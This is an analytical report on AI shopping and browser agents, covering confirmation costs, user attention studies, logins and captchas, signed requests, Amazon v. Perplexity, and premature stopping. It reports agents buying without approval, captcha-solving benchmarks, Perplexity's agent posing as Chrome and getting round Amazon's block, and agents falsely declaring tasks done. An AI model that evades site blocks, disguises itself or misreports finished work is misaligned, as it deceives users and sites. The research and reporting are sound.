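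| | $10 grocery order | $900 flight |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss prevented by asking | 4% × $10 × 50% = $0.20 | 4% × $900 × 50% = $18 |
| Cost of asking | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Should the agent ask? | No | Yes |
| Asking pays if the chance of error is above | 6% | 0.07%, or 1 in 1,500 |

Small changes can reverse either answer. If the agent has switched brands and estimates a 40% chance that the user will mind, asking about the groceries prevents an average loss of $2. If the airline allows free cancellation, so a wrong booking causes the user only $5 worth of trouble, asking about the flight prevents an average loss of 10 cents.

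*c* is higher when the user is away. If the user is asleep and waiting until morning would add an average of $20 to the fare, buying the ticket without asking is narrowly the better choice under the rule. Many people would dislike an agent that spent $900 of their money this way. They could avoid the problem by approving a maximum price before going to bed.

The rule's main weakness is that the agent has to estimate *p*. An agent that has misread a page may wrongly conclude that the user almost certainly wants the order, and under the rule it would then buy without asking. This may have happened with Fowler's eggs. OpenAI's policy of asking before every purchase is cruder, but it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate. The rule is also hard to apply to messages, because nobody can put a dollar figure on the harm from an unwanted email to an employer.

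### How attention limits the benefit

In OpenAI's early tests, Operator made five serious errors per 100 tasks without safeguards, and it asked for 92% of required confirmations. If those figures apply to the same tasks, the number of serious errors left is

*5 × (1 − 0.92 × d)*

If users catch every error shown to them, 0.4 errors per 100 tasks remain, all in actions the agent never asked about. If users catch half, 2.7 remain.

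If users catch half the errors they are shown, raising recall from 92% to 100% would remove only another 0.2 errors. Keeping recall at 92% and getting users to catch three quarters would remove about 1.2. Showing the full delivered price in the confirmation may therefore prevent more errors than raising recall.

The calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to ask before a mistaken action as before a correct one. If the two kinds of failure tend to occur together, and the agent asks before only 60% of its mistaken actions, 3.5 errors remain when users catch half of the mistaken actions they are asked about.

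### What people approve

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday use of these agents. The 113 participants, who lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's tasks.

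One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. A second group of 44 decided only on the ten actions that a model referred to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The remaining 35 first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The table shows how often people approved unrequested actions when the assistant asked.

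| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Asked when a model referred it | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Someone who approved the lounge pass may still have read the question. The money was imaginary, and some participants may have liked the idea, as nearly everyone liked the call to the airport. But the questions often didn't keep the assistant to its original tasks. Even so, participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

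The number of questions doesn't explain these results. The second group answered 10 questions instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, yet it approved slightly more of the unrequested actions.

The third group's rates partly reflect who was asked, since anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no questions about it. This makes little difference for the insurance, because 31 of the 35 people had chosen "ask" for spending. If the other four had all refused, the approval rate would still have been 54%.

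Eight seconds of attention costs about 4 cents at the rate in the earlier example, so asking would be worthwhile even for the $10 groceries. But Yan's participants had nothing else to do. Someone who has to leave other work and remember what the agent was buying will probably lose more than eight seconds.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests that the agent go ahead after a short countdown during which the user can cancel. That would make *c* almost zero for a user who is happy with the action, but it would not protect one who is away from the screen.

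Data from programming tools suggest that attention also declines with practice. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can account for the decline, but people missed most of the commands even at the start. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research on anchoring that offers another explanation. Confirmation requests always show the agent's proposal first, and people in that research agreed more readily with a system's decision if they saw it before forming their own.

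If a similar decline happens with purchases, each trivial question also makes the important ones less effective. Suppose ten questions about $10 grocery orders lower a user's chance of noticing a wrong flight from 50% to 40%. Under the earlier assumptions, the grocery questions prevent an average of $2 in losses, but the drop in attention adds $3.60 to the expected loss on the flight.

Many programmers turn off permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. Anthropic published these figures to justify making its automatic reviewer the default, but they come from records of actual use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the users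 had turned on automatic approval. Approval requests that did not make the effect clear played a part in 31 reports, including some of the 80.

People's own accounts of their attention are less worrying, though perhaps also less reliable. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed said they paid close attention to permission requests, but one interviewee admitted to often approving them without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something".

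### Checking the work without catching the mistake

Even attentive users can miss errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that lets people edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. The participants ran several tasks at once, as people with a slow agent probably would.

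Among finished attempts, the participant and the agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe lists, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely improved, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but a tidier confirmation screen could make users feel safer while doing little to protect them.

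*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among programmers. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A shopper would make a comparable mistake by carefully checking the brand and price but never looking at the delivery date.

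Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed five commercial agents and concluded that users often have to choose between answering many requests and relying on an automatic reviewer they have little or no control over. Tang and colleagues' earlier study of people supervising Operator had suggested that answering many requests is tiring and unreliable.

### What reviewers and users complain about

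Published accounts show what these products are like to use, but not how common each problem is. Reviewers typically try a few tasks soon after a launch and choose ones that will interest readers, while people start forum threads when something has annoyed them. Most of the detailed accounts are about Operator and ChatGPT agent in 2025, so they are less informative about the products of late 2026.

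In the OpenAI forum thread *Constantly asking for permission*, a developer complained that an agent was "repeatedly asking for confirmation" of things already confirmed and could no longer get anything done. The agent used GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's developer interface, so it was probably not a browser agent. People who reviewed browser agents objected less to the number of questions than to having to be there to answer them. An article excerpted in Briefly's *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food* accepted that ChatGPT agent's permission requests were good for safety, but said that for any important task "you can't just walk away".

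**The agent didn't ask a question when it needed to.** In Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*, Casey Newton describes asking Operator to help him buy groceries on Instacart. He expected it to ask where he lived and which shop he used, but it began searching for milk in Des Moines, Iowa. When he told it to use his local shop in San Francisco, it tried to enter the shop's address as his delivery address. He could have answered a question about his location in a few seconds. Fowler's egg case and the later complaints about Instinct are more serious versions of the same failure, because those agents acted before the user could correct them.

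Operator could also raise a likely disagreement with the user before payment. A reviewer for AARP, the American organisation for older people, wrote that Operator reported the requested ice cream was out of stock and asked before switching to a different brand of plant-based hot dogs.

Newton wrote that Operator needed "a lot of hand-holding". According to Futurism, Bloomberg's reviewer, Metz, had ice cream delivered, but only after giving Operator some "guidance and permission". Metz was willing to watch it closely because this was a test, but a customer paying $200 a month to save time has less reason to be patient.

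Some users found the agents slow. Newton needed 15 minutes to get bananas, seltzer and raspberries into a basket. Getting the price of an Uber took five minutes, compared with about ten seconds on his phone. A member of Reddit's ChatGPTPro forum, quoted in another Futurism article, called Operator "simply too slow". Wired later reported that an agent had taken 45 seconds to add eggs to a basket. *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026) cites this example as a design flaw.

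Slowness matters much less if the user can leave while the agent works. The reviewer in MacStories' *Some Early Tests and Notes on ChatGPT Agent* was impressed that the agent worked for an hour on 33 issues of a newsletter "without interrupting me". In Artificial Corner's *My Honest Review of ChatGPT Agent*, the agent took only 23 minutes to make a restaurant list, but it stopped partway through for a Google login, so a user who had gone out would have come back to an unfinished list.

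After failing to change the location from Des Moines, Operator asked Newton for suggestions. He took control, signed in and chose the shop himself. Asking for help was better than continuing with an order in Iowa, but it left him with the hardest part of the task. In November 2026, early testers of GPT-6.2 complained instead that it sometimes marked tasks complete too soon, so users might not find out that work remained.

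### Whether the complaints changed

Agents improved between these reviews. In June 2025, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI gave Operator a marked-up grocery list, and it read "Bananas (5)" as "Bananas 15". The writer found ChatGPT agent, released the following month, "dramatically better" at grocery shopping, but it still made mistakes and was too unreliable to trust. The media company Every was also impressed by the technology, but its *Vibe Check* answered "Not yet" when it came to whether staff reached for the agent.

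Some reviewers were satisfied. *ChatGPT Agent handles my most annoying tasks*, in Tom's Guide, describes an agent that planned five dinners, built a grocery list and checked local prices. The agent didn't have to buy anything, which may partly explain why it went smoothly.

After Anthropic opened Claude in Chrome to more subscribers, Eric Hal Schwartz reviewed it in TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension*. He praised it for organising close to 900 loose files and for checking his reward programmes without supervision, but he worried about supervising it too little. Because he wasn't watching, he wrote, "I might not even know I've been logged into an account."

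The complaints about Instinct in 2026 fit the same change, because those users objected to actions they had not approved. It makes sense that people would worry less about having to guide agents and more about actions they didn't see as agents became able to work alone. But nobody asked the same users about the same tasks over time, and Instinct is a different kind of product from Operator. The older complaint has not disappeared, since OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 still includes advice for developers whose agents ask too often.

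Surveys don't establish how common bad experiences are. Chain Store Age's *Survey* reports that, in research by the media agency Horizon Media, 90% of respondents were satisfied with AI-assisted shopping, and negative experiences with automated purchases happened "40% of the time". It is unclear whether the second figure counts people or purchases. In a Gartner (2026) survey, 54% of shoppers who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check all the information it gave them. This checking also adds work for users, although many of those shoppers were probably using chatbots that could not buy anything.

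### How much autonomy shoppers want

Few people say they want an agent to buy things on its own. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries by the consulting firm Accenture. In that survey, 74% said they would let an agent carry out specific tasks such as returning shoes, but only 32% would let it choose a purchase for them to approve, and 9% would let it choose and pay without approval. In Gartner's survey of 322 Americans, at most 11% said they would let AI make the purchase decision, even for household supplies and personal care.

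Safeguards seem to make people more willing to let agents spend, though surveys disagree about how much. The marketing firm RTB House found that 42% of American millennials would let an agent spend within a $250 budget if they could return the purchase within seven days, and about a third would do so without that right, according to Retail Dive. But Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three quarters of adults surveyed in the United States, Britain and Canada were uncomfortable with autonomous payment even if they could set limits and rules first. The millennials were younger and were considering a specific offer, which may explain much of the gap. Both surveys asked about imagined purchases, and both were conducted by firms that sell marketing or advice to businesses.

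The wording of the question matters too. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would give to an AI system, and found that they were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health. In the Accenture survey, travel was the type of purchase people were least willing to hand over completely, at 7.0%. The two results are compatible if people want an agent to do most of the trip planning but want to approve the booking themselves.

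In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) had 15 people imagine themselves as the shopper in 270 fashion and hotel cases and choose "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically" for each purchase. In the most favourable cases, the product suited the shopper, its description answered their main concern, the price was normal, and they could return or cancel it. Even then, participants chose not to allow automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers, and in 33 of those they chose "confirm first". The participants came from the researchers' own contacts, and two were or became co-authors, but excluding them did not change the main results.

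The 15 people also disagreed with one another, so no single setting would suit them all. But after 30 to 40 answers from one person, a simple statistical model could predict that person's remaining decisions about automatic purchase with a median score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Answers about clothes did not help much in predicting answers about hotels, though the researchers tested this on only one participant.

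Shimizu and colleagues tried two ways of using such information. In the first, a separate model interrupted a purchase only when the product description did not settle the shopper's known concern, such as whether a shoe was too narrow. It made 181 confirmation requests, compared with 657 under a policy of always asking, and it stopped every purchase that lacked evidence on that concern. But it would still have bought many things that participants wanted to approve first, because most of them wanted to be asked even when the evidence was complete.

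The second method gave the shopping agent a short list of rules drawn from one person's answers. This reduced unauthorised purchases for all 16 models tested, by an average of 35 percentage points. When the person had not allowed a purchase, for example, GPT-5.5 bought in 51% of cases without the rules and 17% with them. The agents also became more hesitant, and the share of permitted automatic purchases they failed to make rose from 15% to 36%.

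People may want to approve purchases even when doing so catches few errors. Bartholomew describes an experiment in which travellers deliberately chose trips that didn't match their stated preferences after learning that someone could predict their choices. The ask-or-act rule leaves out this wish to choose, because it treats a question as only a burden unless it prevents a loss. A shopper who enjoys choosing hotels may find an agent acceptable partly because it asks before booking one, but may prefer that it buy washing powder without asking.

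## Stopping at logins, captchas and sites that block agents

An agent that is allowed to buy washing powder without asking the shopper first may still leave the order unfinished because it stopped at a login page. The agent may be unable to get past such a barrier, its maker's rules may forbid it to try, or the site may not allow agents. Stopping counts as underreach only if the user had authorised the agent to finish and it was able to.

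| What the agent meets | Why it stops | Is this underreach? |
|---|---|---|
| A login page, when only the user knows the password | It can't pass | No |
| A captcha that it tries and fails | It can't pass | No |
| A captcha that it could solve | Its maker's rules | Arguable, since the user agreed but the site asked for a person |
| A sign-up form that the user told it to fill in | Its maker's rules | Yes |
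| A notice that the shop doesn't admit AI agents | The site refuses | No, unless the user would have accepted another shop |

Underreach can be deliberate. A company may stop its agent from opening accounts to reduce the number of unwanted ones, even though this leaves some orders unfinished.

### Takeover from start to finish

When ChatGPT agent reaches a login page, it pauses and prompts the user to take control, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*. The user chooses "Take over browser" from a menu and types the password into the shop's page. The browser runs on OpenAI's computers, and the user controls it remotely.

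The system takes no screenshots while the user has control, so the agent doesn't see the password or anything else the user does. When the user hands back control, the agent tries to continue from where it stopped, using what the page now shows. If the user changed the quantity in the basket, the agent has to notice the change itself. Screenshots also resume, so the next one can capture an address or card number still visible on the page.

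The handover can fail. OpenAI warns that the agent may have to re-establish the run or ask the user to take over again. These extra steps take up the user's time but don't count toward the monthly message allowance, which is 40 on the Plus plan.

If the user is away, the order waits, and OpenAI's help page gives no time limit. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index's catalogue of commercial agents, records that the agent can sometimes continue by itself when the user doesn't respond. That might work for a question about which brand to buy, but not for a password that only the user has.

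The session may also expire while the agent waits for the user. Saved cookies often spare the user a repeat login, but each site decides how long a login lasts, and a bank may end one after a few minutes without activity. Suppose the agent fills a basket, asks whether to place the order, and gets approval three hours later. If the shop has signed the user out by then, the user has to take over and log in again before the order can go through, and the basket may have been emptied.

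Scheduled tasks are the most exposed to these interruptions. ChatGPT agent can repeat a task daily, weekly or monthly, but if a user's login lapses before a 6 a.m. order, the user will wake up to find the task paused.

Users can prevent most of these stops by signing in before they leave the computer, but this also lets the agent act in their accounts. Claude in Chrome should encounter fewer login pages because it works in the user's own browser, where the user may already be signed in.

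### What a captcha tests

A captcha is meant to confirm that a person is present. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) explain in *HLL* that a site may show one before a search, login, sign-up or checkout when traffic resembles that of a crawler, a program that collects pages in bulk. Sites use captchas to keep out programs that open fake accounts, submit spam or abuse promotions. The first captchas required people to read distorted text. Later ones require them to pick out images, drag a piece into place or click things in order, and some also check how the visitor moves and clicks.

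A captcha can't distinguish automated visitors that a user has authorised from those that no one has. If it works, it will stop an agent ordering coffee filters for its user as well as a program opening a thousand fake accounts, because both are automated.

How well agents solve captchas depends on the puzzle and the model. *COGNITION* (December 2025) reported that models solved an average of 42.3% of captchas on the first attempt when given the same instructions as people. They reliably solved simple recognition puzzles, such as selecting objects in a grid. Success rates stayed below 20% on six kinds of puzzle, including counting dice and placing a dot in the right spot.

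In newer results published in June 2026, Song and colleagues tested eight models on ten kinds of captcha. The model looked at a page, clicked or dragged, and then saw the updated page. The table shows results for five of the models on three kinds of captcha, on clean pages.

| Model | Average of all ten | Typing out text | Clicking icons in order | Restoring scrambled tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
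| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 100% | 55.5% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 100% | 28.25% | 53.75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 100% | 25.25% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 100% | 22.25% | 0% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 55.75% | 0% | 0% |

The average across the eight models was about 47%, a little above the December figure, but the two tests used different puzzles and models. The differences between models are more informative, because users whose agents run on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have very different experiences if both agents were free to attempt the puzzles. All of these scores also somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because success fell when the researchers added clutter to the page, made the puzzles harder, or required the recorded clicks and drags to fit the answer.

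*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reports that people solved 98.8% of a new set of puzzles, designed to exploit agents' weaknesses, at the first attempt. All six models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did far worse. The agents often attended to the right part of the page but took the wrong action, such as pressing "Submit" when they should have rotated a picture, so extra attempts didn't help much. These results show that in February 2026 a site could still build a captcha that separates people from agents, but not that the captchas on ordinary shops do so.

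*Broken Gates* (Wang et al., July 2026) provides the best evidence on how complete agent products handle widely used captcha services. Agents running in the cloud frequently solved image grids and puzzles of simple to medium difficulty. Two other products, Manus and BrowserOS, often recognised the captcha and interacted with it but still failed. Success depended less on how well an agent planned than on whether its maker had equipped it to solve captchas.

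None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026, which probably do better. So when an agent built on one of those models stops at a common captcha, it is more likely following its maker's rules than failing to solve the puzzle.

### Company rules on captchas and new accounts

OpenAI had Operator leave captchas to the user. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from "bypassing bot authorizations", which presumably covers captchas and similar checks.

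| Barrier | Operator | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Asked the user to take over | Needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information |
| Captcha | Asked the user to take over | May not bypass it |
| New account | Paused for the user in Tang and colleagues' tests | May not create one |

When Operator reached a captcha, it prompted the user to take control, solve it in the same window and hand the browser back. With Claude in Chrome, the page is open in the user's own browser, so the user can solve the captcha there and tell Claude to continue.

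Anthropic bans Claude in Chrome from creating accounts, and users can't override the ban through a permission prompt. When a purchase requires a new account, the user has to create it themselves or find a shop that allows guest checkout.

OpenAI keeps a list of websites that ChatGPT agent may not visit, and tasks on those sites do not proceed. Employers can block more sites in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. If Claude can't reach a site that the user can open normally, the user may need to ask a workplace administrator.

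Handing captchas to the user seems a sensible rule. A captcha checks whether a person is present, so an agent that solves one gives the site a false answer, even if the user would have gladly solved it. The handover takes a few seconds if the user is there, but a user who is away may lose the order. Someone who has just authorised the purchase could fairly object that the shop would have been paid whoever solved the captcha.

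The ban on new accounts inconveniences users more, since filling in forms is one of the chores people most want to delegate. But opening an account means accepting further agreements, which the person who asked for coffee filters may not have considered. Anthropic loses little by including the ban, because Claude in Chrome isn't allowed to buy the filters anyway.

### Signed requests

A site has to recognise agents before it can treat them differently from people. Every browser sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. Any program can send the same line, so an agent can look like an ordinary copy of Chrome.

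ChatGPT agent offers better proof. According to the AI Agent Index, it signs every request it sends using HTTP Message Signatures, a public technical standard. It works like this:

1. OpenAI keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one.
2. When the agent asks a shop for a page, its software uses the secret key to compute a signature over selected parts of the request.
3. The request carries three extra lines: the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address "https://chatgpt.com" as the sender.
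4. The shop's computers check the signature against the public key. If someone has forged it or altered a part that it covers, the check fails.

The user-agent string on these requests can still resemble Chrome's, so a shop that checks only that string may mistake the agent for a person. Checking the signature shows the shop where the request came from.

The shop can then admit the agent without a captcha, let it browse but not check out, or turn it away. OpenAI publishes instructions for site owners who want to add ChatGPT agent to their allowlist.

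A valid signature identifies the company behind the agent but not what the user asked for, so an unwanted order like Fowler's eggs would still pass the check. Companies also have mixed incentives to sign, because an agent that identifies itself is easier both to admit and to block. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported in September that Amazon planned to block OpenAI's and Google's agents too. A company that expects a refusal has a reason to let its agent pass as an ordinary browser, which Amazon accused Perplexity of doing.

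### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity runs an AI search engine and makes Comet, a browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. When the user asks, the Assistant can sign in to the user's Amazon account, search for products and buy them.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's version of how its dispute with Perplexity began. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own, which made returns difficult, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Perplexity's Comet agent working in customers' accounts while presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block.

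Amazon sued Perplexity for computer fraud on 4 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar California law. The central question was whether the users' permission was enough to let the Assistant into their accounts when Amazon had told Perplexity to keep out.

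Perplexity answered that the only relevant access was by Comet's users (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amazon replied that the agent existed on Perplexity's system and did the sending and receiving, even if it reached the shop through a user's computer (MLex, *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI*, 2025).

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold about a week later, before it took effect.

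On 4 August, the appeals court threw out the injunction, based on the route the data took. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Comet runs on the user's machine and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The Assistant takes screenshots there, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, which the judges took to mean a person or a company. They held that the Assistant is a tool, so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the tool's help.

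The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent, according to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. That worry seems well founded, because if it is the user who accesses the site, a rule that made the agent's visit a crime would apply to the user.

The ruling covers only those two hacking laws and the facts then before the court. The court assessed how likely Amazon was to succeed and did not decide the case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the result could differ for an agent that has more autonomy or whose maker's servers communicate directly with the website. ChatGPT agent's browser runs on OpenAI's computers, so this ruling may protect OpenAI less than it protects Perplexity.

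Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal and lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on how Comet worked, so new evidence about that could matter a good deal. Amazon's hacking claims have gone badly so far, but the ruling left the contract question open.

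### Who should decide whether an agent may enter

Amazon argues that a shop should know when software is acting for a customer and be able to refuse it. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents with food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision on whether to take part. In his letter, Kaba added that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it didn't offer customers the option to add a product to an existing delivery. He also cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, and complained that Amazon had to pay for investigating an agent that concealed itself.

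Amazon raised similar objections when it blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, in September 2026. Constantin reports that Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods.

Perplexity accused Amazon of "blocking user choice" and argued that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising and upselling (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). On this view, account holders who may shop through Safari or Chrome should also be free to use Comet. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", and it found Amazon's evidence that the Assistant might pick the wrong product or price to be weak and abstract.

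Several tests support Amazon's worry about bad choices, at least for agents in general, because page layout and preselected extras led agents to choose badly. But in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, a "Sponsored" label made models slightly less likely to choose a product, so a retailer that sells advertising would also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Customers can judge whether an agent buys well and stop using it if it doesn't.

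Requiring agents to identify themselves is easier to defend than blocking them. A shop that can recognise an agent can investigate a strange order or show the agent a simpler checkout, and the customer loses little. But agents that identify themselves need some chance of access in return, because blocking every signed request would keep out only the honest agents.

In its notice to Muse users, Amazon said that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed", and the appeals court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. He also objects that relying on such terms would mean people had to check their permission to visit every site they use.

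An agent that finds a notice like Amazon's should therefore tell the user before doing anything else on the site. If the user asked only for "two packs of size 4 coffee filters, under $15 with delivery", the agent can look for them at another shop without going beyond the request. If the user asked for them from Amazon, it should stop and leave the order to the user.

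## Giving up too early and pressing on too long

A notice that bars AI agents makes it easy to decide to stop, but most obstacles are less clear. If a search for size 4 coffee filters finds nothing, the shop may not sell them, or the agent may have typed too many words into the search box. The agent has to decide whether to continue, and it may give up too early or keep trying too long.

| | The agent keeps going | The agent stops |
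|---|---|---|
| **The task is feasible** | Correct | Premature abandonment, a form of underreach |
| **The task is infeasible as stated** | Wasted effort, and sometimes overreach | Correct, if the agent tells the user why |

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of programming agents, calls these errors "premature handoff" and "over-persistence". It judges the decision to stop by the evidence the agent had at the time. By that standard, an agent that quits after one failed search for a product has stopped too early, even if the shop turns out not to stock it.

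A single success rate can hide whether an agent gives up too early or presses on too long. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, ten of them infeasible. The first finishes 72 of the 90 feasible tasks, gives up on the other 18, and correctly stops on all ten infeasible ones. The second finishes 82 feasible tasks but never recognises an infeasible one. Both score 82%. The first leaves more feasible tasks undone, while the second presses on with all ten infeasible ones and may buy a substitute or invent a missing email in some of them.

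### What makes an agent stop early

Ordinary web pages give an agent many poor reasons to stop.

| What happens | What the agent may wrongly conclude | What it should try first |
|---|---|---|
| A search finds nothing | The shop doesn't sell the product | A shorter search, or the shop's categories |
| A pop-up covers the page | The page is unusable | Closing the pop-up |
| The page loads slowly | The site is down | Waiting, then taking another screenshot |
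| Two products fit the request | It can't choose | Rereading the request, then asking the user |
| An error appears after "Place order" | The order failed | Looking in the order history |
| The step limit is close | There is nothing left to do | Saving the work and reporting what remains |

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how agents cope with several of these problems. They ran 519 tasks twice on copies of consumer websites, once normally and once with a complication such as a slow response, an overlay or a temporary server error. A competent user could get past every complication. With the complications, the pass rate of six agents that read the page as text fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points. People's first-attempt pass rate on 140 of the tasks fell by 10.0 points.

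Slow pages did relatively little harm. Agents struggled more when they had to back out of a blocked route or check whether the website had saved a change.

In 75% of the classified failures for these six agents, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, submitted a return on a copy of Amazon, received a false success message, and finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status, so a user would wait for a refund that wasn't coming.

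That 75% leaves out failed runs that fitted none of the researchers' categories, most of which ended without the agent declaring that it had finished. The published pass rates imply that about 110 of Claude Opus 4.7's 355 failures and 140 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 373 were left out, but none of the failures by the four GPT and Gemini agents in the same set-up. Some of these runs hit the 40-step limit, and others may have run out of time or given up. The Claude agents were therefore less likely than the other four to end a failed run by declaring it finished, though when they did declare a run finished, they were wrong more than half the time.

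Agents that gather information can also stop with only part of the answer. *GTA* (2026) found early stopping in 40 of the 100 failed web tasks it sampled. A shopping agent would make the same mistake if it compared prices, including delivery, at only two of the three shops the user named.

The software around the model ends some runs itself. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) traced early stops to repeated actions, invalid commands and step limits. An agent that planned the whole task in advance stopped early 28 times, compared with 24 for one that chose each step as it went. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), unsuccessful runs clustered at the 50-step limit. *WebArena-Pro* also warns against treating every short run as giving up, since an agent may have finished an easy lookup.

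Training can also make an agent stop early. *Back to Basics* (2026) trained a web agent on short exercises of one or two basic operations, and its median run on one set of full tasks fell from 80 steps to nine. The study then removed the final "done" step from the training examples. On two other sets of tasks, the agent ran to its action limit in 96% of attempts but succeeded about as often as before. It had been stopping early because it didn't know how to do the rest of the task, so telling it to keep trying would probably not have helped.

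### When the agent can't tell whether an order went through

An agent clicks "Place order" for the coffee filters and the page times out. The agent can't tell from the screen whether the request failed, the shop is still processing it, or the order exists but hasn't yet appeared in the order history.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, worked out what each response leads to in a similar problem with programming tools. Applied to the filters, their scheme gives these numbers of orders:

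| Agent's response | The request failed | The shop is still processing it | The order exists but isn't listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the order again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Repeat the request with its original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The key in the second row is an idempotency key, a code sent with a request so that the shop can recognise a repeat and not act on it again. Without one, the agent risks a duplicate order if it retries and no order if it stops.

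The better choice depends on the cost of each mistake. If a duplicate costs the user *D*, a missing order costs *M*, and the chance that the first order went through is *q*, retrying is better on average when

*q < M / (D + M)*

Suppose returning a second pack of filters costs $6 in postage and trouble, and going without filters costs $2. The agent should retry only if *q* is below 25%. For a non-refundable $900 flight that would cost $50 more to book later, *q* would have to be below about 5%.

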